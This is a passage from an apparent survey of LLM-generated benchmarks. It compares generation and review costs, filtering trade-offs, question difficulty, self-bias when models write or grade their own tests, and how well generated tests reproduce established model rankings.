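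### Reported costs and what they cover

Reported costs for other generators are much lower, partly because the figures measure different things. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that updates MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images, with recent pictures from the web. Language models write the questions, and tools such as object detectors and text readers help check the answers. Question writing accounts for about 60% of the cost of an update.

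*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles in which the test-taker must work out a rule from examples, such as how to reorder a sequence. A model writes each rule as a program, along with a second program that reverses it. The pipeline keeps the rule only if the second program restores the original input in every test. It can then make more puzzles from that rule using only new inputs, which takes much less work than inventing another rule.

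*SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) generates ambiguous and unanswerable questions about database tables. If a table has one column for the weight of airline baggage and another for the number of pieces, a model suggests a term that covers both, such as "baggage limit". Templates then produce one SQL query for each meaning at no cost, and the model writes the question.

The table compares these generators with FinInteract and with BenchMaker and YourBench, the two text-first generators described earlier.

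| Generator | Date and models | Reported cost | What the figure covers | Audited quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker, Yuan and colleagues | February 2025, GPT-4o mini | $0.005 per item | Writing and automatic checks | 7.5% of 80 items wrong |
| YourBench, Shashidhar and colleagues | April 2025, several models | Under $15 for seven question sets modelled on MMLU subjects | Model calls | About 85% of 2,000 questions from a different set valid |
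| SQUAB, Papicchio and colleagues | November 2025, GPT-4o | $4.53 for 713 ambiguous questions | Model calls | One expert rated 24 questions, with 88% of ratings "High" |
| A2RBench, Ma and colleagues | May 2026, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models | $0.19 per new rule, $0.005 per variation, $0.016 per problem on average | Model calls | Program check of each rule and its reverse |
| FinInteract, Wang and colleagues | 2026, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | $0.31 per accepted item | Model calls, including failed candidates | 1 of 60 items rejected |
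| MMBench-Live, Liu and colleagues | July 2026, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | About $30 for 5,900 items | One automated update | 96.06% of sampled answers correct |

The average costs depend on what counts as an item. A2RBench's $0.016 is the total cost divided by 1,054 problems, but 351 of those are copies of other problems with the symbols swapped. Without the copies, the average is $0.024. The remaining 703 problems use only 72 different rules, which works out to about $0.23 per rule. A judge model, rather than the program check, decides whether the examples in a puzzle point to only one rule.

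A more expensive model doesn't necessarily write better items. BenchMaker cost $0.084 per item with GPT-4o, 17 times as much as with GPT-4o mini, yet the LLM judge rated the mathematics answer keys no higher. Checking can be cheap, as having GPT-4o mini check its own work and answer its own questions again added only about a tenth of a cent per item.

SQUAB is the clearest example of how a simple price can mislead. Papicchio and colleagues compared it with a single prompt that asks GPT-4o for ambiguous questions. On tables from a public benchmark, both methods cost about $0.006 per question. On tables from a real organisation, SQUAB produced 319 valid questions for $5.15, or $0.016 each, while the single prompt produced 164 for $25.67, or $0.16 each. The gap was widest for questions with words such as "every", which can apply to a group or to each of its members. A valid one cost less than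 $0.02 with SQUAB and $0.69 with the single prompt.

Three of the papers also compare their costs with those of human work, and all three comparisons rely on the researchers' own estimates:

- Papicchio and colleagues put the cost of 698 human-written questions at $1,105, or $1.58 each, based on the total annotation time for the dataset they came from. This is the basis for their claim that SQUAB cuts costs by up to 99%.
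- Ma and colleagues estimate $25–50 per problem for ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and $8–12 for GSM8K. They assume a wage of $50 an hour, because neither benchmark has published its costs.
- Liu and colleagues put the human cost of a dataset the size of theirs at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, judging from earlier studies of other datasets.

Generated questions would still cost less to write even if these estimates were far off. But the estimates compare human-written questions with generated ones that nobody has fully reviewed, and the 99% saving depends on doing little or no review. If a person earning $30 an hour spent five minutes on each of SQUAB's 713 questions, the review would cost about $1,780, more than the estimated cost of the human-written questions.

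Even measuring the error rate can cost more than generating the questions. For MMBench-Live, people checked the questions for three different samples, each a tenth of the images, which makes roughly 1,770 checks. At one minute each and $30 an hour, the checks would cost about $885, nearly 30 times as much as the update.

### How much review is worth paying for

At FinInteract's price of $0.31 per accepted item, 10,000 items cost $3,100. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each item, reviewing them all costs another $25,000, or $2.50 per item. If an automatic check flags a fifth of the items as doubtful and the reviewer reviews only those, the total review cost is $5,000.

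To compare the results, we assume that 5% of the items are wrong and that the flagged fifth contains 70% of the wrong ones. We also assume that reviewers remove 90% of the wrong items they see and no correct ones.

| Items reviewed | Total spending | Wrong items left | Accepted-error rate | Cost per usable item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,100 | 500 | 5.0% | $0.33 |
| The flagged fifth | $8,100 | 185 | 1.9% | $0.85 |
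| All | $28,100 | 50 | 0.5% | $2.96 |

Judged only by the cost per usable item, review never pays in this example, because it removes wrong items without adding correct ones. The builder also has to decide how much it is worth to avoid a wrong key. Let *L* be the loss from leaving one wrong key in the benchmark, *p* the probability that an item is wrong, *d* the share of wrong items that a reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of reviewing one item. A review is worth its cost if

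*pdL* > *r*

In the flagged fifth of the items, 17.5% are wrong, so reviewing them pays if a wrong key costs the builder more than about $16. Only 1.9% of the other items are wrong, so reviewing those pays only if a wrong key costs more than about $148. Between these two amounts, it is best to review only the flagged items.

A company that wants a rough comparison of a few models may lose almost nothing from a wrong key and can skip the review. For a public leaderboard that many developers use to choose a model, $148 may be a low estimate of the loss from each wrong key. The loss is also greater when the leading models have close scores.

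Whether to review only flagged items depends on how well the flags pick out wrong ones. The model reviewer that Zhu and Choi used on database questions found only 24.5% of the errors. If the flagged fifth of the items contained only 24.5% of the wrong ones, reviewing the flagged items would be worthwhile when a wrong key costs more than $45, and reviewing the rest when it costs more than $59. Flagging would then make little difference, and the builder would usually do best to review either everything or nothing.

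Testing the flags also costs money. Reviewing 300 of the unflagged items would cost $750 in this example but reveal only five or six wrong keys if the flags work as assumed, so it would give only a rough estimate of the error rate among unflagged items.

Harder questions raise all of these amounts. If a specialist who earns $50 an hour needs two hours to review a mathematics problem, the review costs $100, and a wrong answer key has to be 40 times as costly before review is worth the money.

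### Stricter filters and lower yields

Instead of paying reviewers, the builder can generate more items and filter them more strictly. If *k* is the cost of writing and checking one item, *e* the share of items that are wrong before filtering, and *t* the share of correct items that the filter accepts, then

cost per usable item = *k* / ((1 − *e*)*t*)

A filter that rejects half of the correct items doubles this cost, which is affordable when an item costs a few cents. KGQAGen discarded 30% of its items, which raised its generation cost per accepted item by 43%.

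Suppose a strict filter costs $0.10 per item and accepts half of the correct items but only a tenth of the wrong ones. Mei and Douglas's combined checks on mathematical statements came close to rejecting half of the correct ones on one of their test sets. To end up with 9,500 correct items, as in the review example, the builder has to start with 20,000, of which 1,000 are wrong. The total cost is

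20,000 × ($0.31 + $0.10) = $8,200

and 100 wrong items remain. Reviewing the flagged fifth costs almost the same, $8,100, but leaves 185 wrong items. Under these assumptions, the strict filter is the better buy, provided that its errors really are as rare as the builder believes. Someone still has to audit a sample to find out.

A strict filter also requires many source passages. FinInteract used about nine passages for each accepted item, so 20,000 items would require nearly 180,000 passages. Wang and colleagues think the supply of suitable passages, not the price of model calls, limits the size of their benchmark.

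Low yields can also make a benchmark lopsided, because some kinds of question fail more often than others. FinInteract was meant to include questions that are ambiguous between a company's original filing and a later, corrected one. This was the main ambiguity in 264 of the available passages, but the finished benchmark contains no such question. In 157 of its 173 items, the ambiguity is about which part of a company a figure covers or how to define the figure.

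This problem doesn't show in an average price. If only one passage in a hundred led to a draft, the failed writing calls alone would cost about $2 per item, instead of $0.16. A builder who keeps generating until the benchmark reaches its target size will mostly add questions that are easy to produce. To cover the rare kinds, the builder has to set a separate target for each and pay more for some of them.

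### Cheaper models and the price of expert time

Model calls of a given quality quickly get cheaper, so the 2025 prices in the table of generators are probably well above current prices for the same quality.

Expert time doesn't become cheaper in the same way. If model calls became ten times cheaper and wages stayed the same, the options for the 10,000 items would change as follows:

| Option | Cost now | Cost with model calls ten times cheaper |
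|---|---|---|
| No review | $3,100 | $310 |
| Review of the flagged fifth | $8,100 | $5,310 |
| Full review | $28,100 | $25,310 |
| Strict filter, no review | $8,200 | $820 |

Full review would become only 10% cheaper. The strict filter, which now costs about as much as reviewing the flagged fifth, would cost less than a sixth as much. Builders therefore have a growing incentive to generate many more items than they need, discard most automatically, and save their reviewers for audits and items the filters can't settle.

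Lower model prices do not change how much a wrong answer key must cost to justify review, because that depends only on the reviewers and the error rate. Better models could raise this threshold by making fewer mistakes. If the share of wrong items halved, reviewers would find half as many errors per item reviewed, and a wrong key would have to cost twice as much to justify review.

A builder benefits fully from falling prices only if models of last year's quality are good enough. Questions meant to challenge the newest models may need the newest models to write and check them, and these usually cost more.

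## Difficulty, self-bias and rankings after the errors are removed

A benchmark with a fully correct answer key can still be a poor test if its questions are too easy or favour the model that wrote them. *BenchBench* (2026), which evaluates language models as benchmark designers, therefore recommends treating validity and difficulty separately. It also recommends reporting how well the questions distinguish between models and how stable the resulting ranking is.

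### Valid questions that are too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. The questions in both tests are about Wikipedia passages.

CondaQA groups its questions into *bundles*, in which one question applies to several slightly different passages. A model is consistent only if it answers correctly for every passage in the bundle. In one bundle, the question is whether a man could use his guitar after a fire. In the original passage, the fire destroyed nearly everything he owned except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar burned too.

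The original instructions for crowdworkers gave poor results with GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers wrote new prompts. The model then wrote eight questions per passage, and the program kept the first one that passed a series of checks, each of which was another call to a model. One of the researchers judged whether the questions in the final samples followed the original guidelines for annotators, and found that 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions were valid.

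Sixteen language-technology researchers also compared generated questions with the originals. They rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The differences were two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP, so the generated and original questions were about equally valid. Generating the questions cost much less than the original crowdsourcing, but the human checks cost $2,000, of which $256 paid for the comparison and $1,744 for 1,242 answers to the generated questions.

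To remove ambiguous questions, the researchers had three people answer each one and kept it if at least two agreed. Five models then took both versions. DROP's score measures how many words a reply shares with the answer key.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
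| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of seven points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The clearest exception is Llama's consistency, which fell from 51.2% to 36.4% of complete CondaQA bundles. These percentages would match samples of only 43 and 44 bundles, a difference of about six bundles.

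Difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The generated questions had to pass the agreement test, while the originals came with their published answers, so any wrong keys or ambiguous wording left in the originals would lower the scores on them. There are also signs that the originals are harder, since the human-written CondaQA questions are much longer. Gill and colleagues suspect that their own prompts, which split the task into simple steps, made the generated questions more valid but also easier.

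Ambiguity can also make generated questions look hard. *InfoSynth* (2026) describes a generator of programming problems whose last step clears up unclear cases in the text. This step raised most tested models' accuracy by 5–15%, so part of the earlier difficulty came from the wording.

### Filters that remove the hard questions

Many pipelines keep a question only if a model's answer matches the answer key. This check often removes questions with wrong keys, but it also removes correctly keyed questions that the model gets wrong.

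Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured this effect on tests of grammar. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". Three language models checked the labels of English and Quebec French pairs from published datasets that include every human judgment. As a filter, the three models were worse than a single human judge at finding pairs whose labels people reject.

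It also flagged many pairs whose labels people support. For ten other language models, those pairs were 18.9 points harder than the ones the filter accepted. The gap appeared in all 70 combinations of tested model and validator, and again in a Dutch dataset. If *h* is the share of sound pairs that the filter removes, their average score rises by

18.9 × *h* points

A filter that removes a tenth of the sound pairs therefore adds about 1.9 points, whereas removing the same number at random would add nothing on average. The pairs that a single human judge flagged were easier, so the problem is worse when a model does the filtering. The filter removes the pairs a benchmark needs, which are those that people get right and models get wrong.

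Some builders filter in the opposite direction and keep the questions that models get wrong. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images, four models answered 2,200 generated questions. The 1,013 questions that at most two models got right went to human reviewers, including 147 that none got right. Those 147 may be hard, ambiguous or wrong.

The results of this kind of filter also depend on the model that runs it. DrBencher, which combines research questions with arithmetic, discards any question that gpt-oss-120b, the model that wrote it, can answer. When Lee and colleagues reran the filter with Llama 4 Maverick, 78.8% of the questions that had passed with gpt-oss-120b passed again, and Llama answered the rest. The 89 questions that passed both filters had the same answer keys in both runs, because code had computed the keys before either filter ran. Even with correct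 keys, the selection isn't neutral, because a test made up of questions that one model failed puts that model at a disadvantage.

### Models that take their own tests

More often, the generating model has an advantage. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call it *self-bias* and measure it against an established benchmark that people wrote. Some tests are harder than others, so they first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

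*R*(*M*, *D*) = score of model *M* on test *D* / average score of the reference models on *D*

The self-bias of *M* is then

*B*(*M*) = *R*(*M*, test written by *M*) − *R*(*M*, test written by people)

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, while *M* scores 66% on the human-written test and 72% on its own. The two ratios are 1.10 and 1.20, so the self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models wrote tests with BenchMaker, the generator that needs only a description of the skill. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 percentage points if the reference models score 60%. The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline because some of the models had probably seen them in training. A statistical test found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Models that have seen a human-written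 test do unusually well on it, which makes their self-bias look smaller than it is.

To find the causes, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time:

| Source of bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-written questions with the model's own keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topic | The model's questions, with o3-mini's wording and keys | 0.025 | 0.008 |
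| Style | Human-written questions in the model's wording, with the original keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they overlap or partly cancel out. Wrong answer keys are by far the largest part, because a model gets the point when it repeats the mistake it made in the key.

The effect follows from simple algebra. Suppose that one model gives answer *y* to a question with probability *p*(*y*), and another gives it with probability *q*(*y*). A model agrees with a key that it wrote itself with probability Σ*p*(*y*)² or Σ*q*(*y*)², and with a key from the other model with probability Σ*p*(*y*)*q*(*y*). On average, the advantage of writing one's own key is

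½(Σ*p*(*y*)² + Σ*q*(*y*)²) − Σ*p*(*y*)*q*(*y*) = ½Σ(*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*))²

A sum of squares can't be negative. The advantage disappears only if both models give every answer equally often.

Symbolic verification can therefore remove much of the self-bias. If a query corrects the model's wrong keys, the model no longer gains from repeating its mistakes. But a query checks one item at a time, and bias in topic comes from the choice of items. If a share *w*ₖ of the questions is about topic *k*, and a model answers a share *a*ₖ of those correctly, its score is

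Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Suppose model A answers 90% of history questions and 60% of chemistry questions correctly, while model B answers 70% and 85%. On a test split equally between the two subjects, B scores 77.5% and A scores 75%. If A writes the test and makes 70% of the questions about history, A scores 81% and B scores 74.5%, even though every answer key is correct.

Taking subjects from an outside list helps limit the question-writing model's influence on what is asked. KGQAGen starts from Wikipedia's list of important articles, though GPT-4.1 still decides which facts around each one to ask about. Running a query can't detect bias in style, because rewording a question changes neither the query nor its result. A semantic check confirms that the new wording means the same thing, but not that it is equally easy for all models to understand.

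### Writing the test and grading the answers

Translations have no single correct answer, so someone has to grade them. A model that both writes the texts and grades the translations can favour itself at both steps. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that the models are weaker in (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text graded its translations.

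The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better and models can tie.

| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. At most one of them can be the best translator, so at least two of these tests picked the wrong winner. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the others. For Claude, this is

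1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550

A negative number means that the model favours itself. The other two models both ranked Claude last.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, while a separate program grades | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades translations of texts that people wrote | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

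Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models favoured themselves more when they also graded. The middle row makes this less clear, because grading alone produced a larger bias for Gemini and GPT than doing both jobs. That row uses different texts, so the comparison is rough, but the figures suggest that grading is the bigger problem. A benchmark with fixed keys and exact matching avoids the grading bias, but one that uses an LLM to grade free-form replies does not.

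The bias from writing seems to come mostly from repetitive texts. In the weaker languages, each model reused its own set of words and phrases, and Gemini got stuck repeating itself in 22% of its texts. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini translated it as a normal sentence about "various other activities". Gemini was generally better than the other two models at cleaning up such texts.

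Models also avoid setting tasks they can't do themselves. When the models had to supply a reference translation with each text, the texts were easier to translate than when they wrote the text alone. Question generators usually write the question and the answer key together, so they may well avoid hard questions too.

Much of the bias disappears in languages that the models know well. With chatbot prompts in English and Korean, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and about −0.2 for GPT. With prompts in Bemba, it ranged from −0.18 to −0.39.

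### What reduces the bias

Choosing more varied texts reduces the bias somewhat. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most varied. With an independent grader, the varied texts reduced the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT. For Claude, it went from −0.205 to slightly above zero. When the models also did the grading, the improvement was smaller for Claude and too small to be reliable for GPT.

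*SILENCER* tests one remedy for each source of bias. The generators pool their lists of topics, a randomly chosen model rewords each question, and the model that wrote the answer key reconsiders it after reading the other models' answers. The program then combines questions from several generators into one test. In the final version, a generator contributes more questions if the models' scores on its own test are similar to their scores on the combined test.

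The correlations in the table are with the human-written benchmark. The starting biases differ a little from those above because this experiment used more reference models, in random selections.

| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With the three remedies | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
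| With questions from several generators | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| With weighted shares | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

In mathematics, the three remedies together removed only about a sixth of the bias. Combining questions from several models removed most of the rest, largely because each model then has an advantage only on the questions it wrote. If five models each write a fifth of the test, a bias of 0.100 would fall to 0.020. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

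The weighting rewards agreement among the generators, so the combined test keeps any mistakes or topic preferences that most of them share. This experiment can't reveal that weakness, because a self-bias near zero means only that no generator has a special advantage over the others.

### What a high correlation shows

Even a biased test can put models in roughly the right order. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 models' scores on BenchMaker's questions with their scores on established benchmarks. The correlation was 0.967 for MMLU-Pro, 0.958 for HellaSwag and 0.935 for MATH, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. For questions written with a plain prompt, the correlations were 0.850, 0.821 and 0.687, so BenchMaker's extra steps improved the test.

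But the 12 models differed widely in ability. They were GPT-3.5 Turbo, the larger Qwen-Plus and ten small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, some of them early chatbots. Almost any sensible test would rank Qwen-Plus above the small models.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the models' scores on the established benchmark. Suppose that a model's score on the generated test, put on the same scale, equals its established score plus a random discrepancy. A correlation of *r* then implies that the discrepancies have a standard deviation of

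σ√(1/*r*² − 1)

For *r* = 0.967, the typical discrepancy is 0.26σ, or about four points if the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The generated test would then almost always put two models in the right order if they were 20 points apart, but would do so only about 64% of the time if they were two points apart, compared with 50% by chance. Among models whose scores have a standard deviation of only three points, discrepancies of the same size would lower the correlation to about 0.60.

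The same generator did much worse in the *SILENCER* experiments, where its correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.68. Those experiments used stronger models, several different generators and 50 questions per subject instead of 500, so the smaller gaps between models are only one possible reason for the drop.

YourBench, which writes questions from documents, appears to do even better than BenchMaker. Shashidhar and colleagues used it to write new versions of seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, and tested eight models on both versions. They report that the average scores put the models in exactly the same order, a rank correlation of 1. The averages printed in their table contradict this, since Qwen2.5 7B comes second on the generated version and fourth on the original. Those averages don't match the subject scores in the same table, however. Recalculated from the subject scores,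 the two orders are indeed identical:

| Model | Original MMLU subjects | YourBench version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The models in second to fourth place are almost six points apart on the original questions but only about half a point apart on the generated ones. Each average on the generated questions has a standard error of nearly one point, so a new batch could easily change the order of these models, which means the perfect correlation is partly luck.

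The new questions, which Shashidhar and colleagues describe as harder, are harder in only some subjects. Qwen2.5 72B's score fell from 91% to 52% in social science but rose slightly in anatomy. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52%, although they had ranged from 80% to 92% on the original questions. Hard questions could cause this, but so could a large share of wrong answer keys, or of questions that make no sense without the article. An audit of the social science questions would show the cause.

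These shifts between subjects also explain much of why the rank correlation across all 56 combinations of model and subject was weaker, at only 0.30. The generated version can therefore give a fair idea of which model is better overall, but its scores don't show which subjects are hard for a model.

The reading tests fit the same pattern. On DROP, where the five models' original scores span 24 points, the generated version kept their order. On CondaQA, where the scores span 11 points, GPT-4o went from last on the original to first on the generated version. In the translation study, Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba, even though they ranked one another differently.

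A high correlation with an established benchmark can also mislead if that benchmark contains errors. Correcting a sample of BIRD moved some database systems by as many as nine places, so a generated test that matched the old ranking perfectly would have been wrong. Generating the test a second time and comparing the results does not help much either. Yuan and colleagues did this with reworded instructions and got an average correlation of 0.984, but the same model wrote both tests, so any preference for certain topics would appear in both. A better trial for a generated test would use several generators and a group of models with similar scores, and report how often the test orders close pairs the same way as a carefully checked benchmark.
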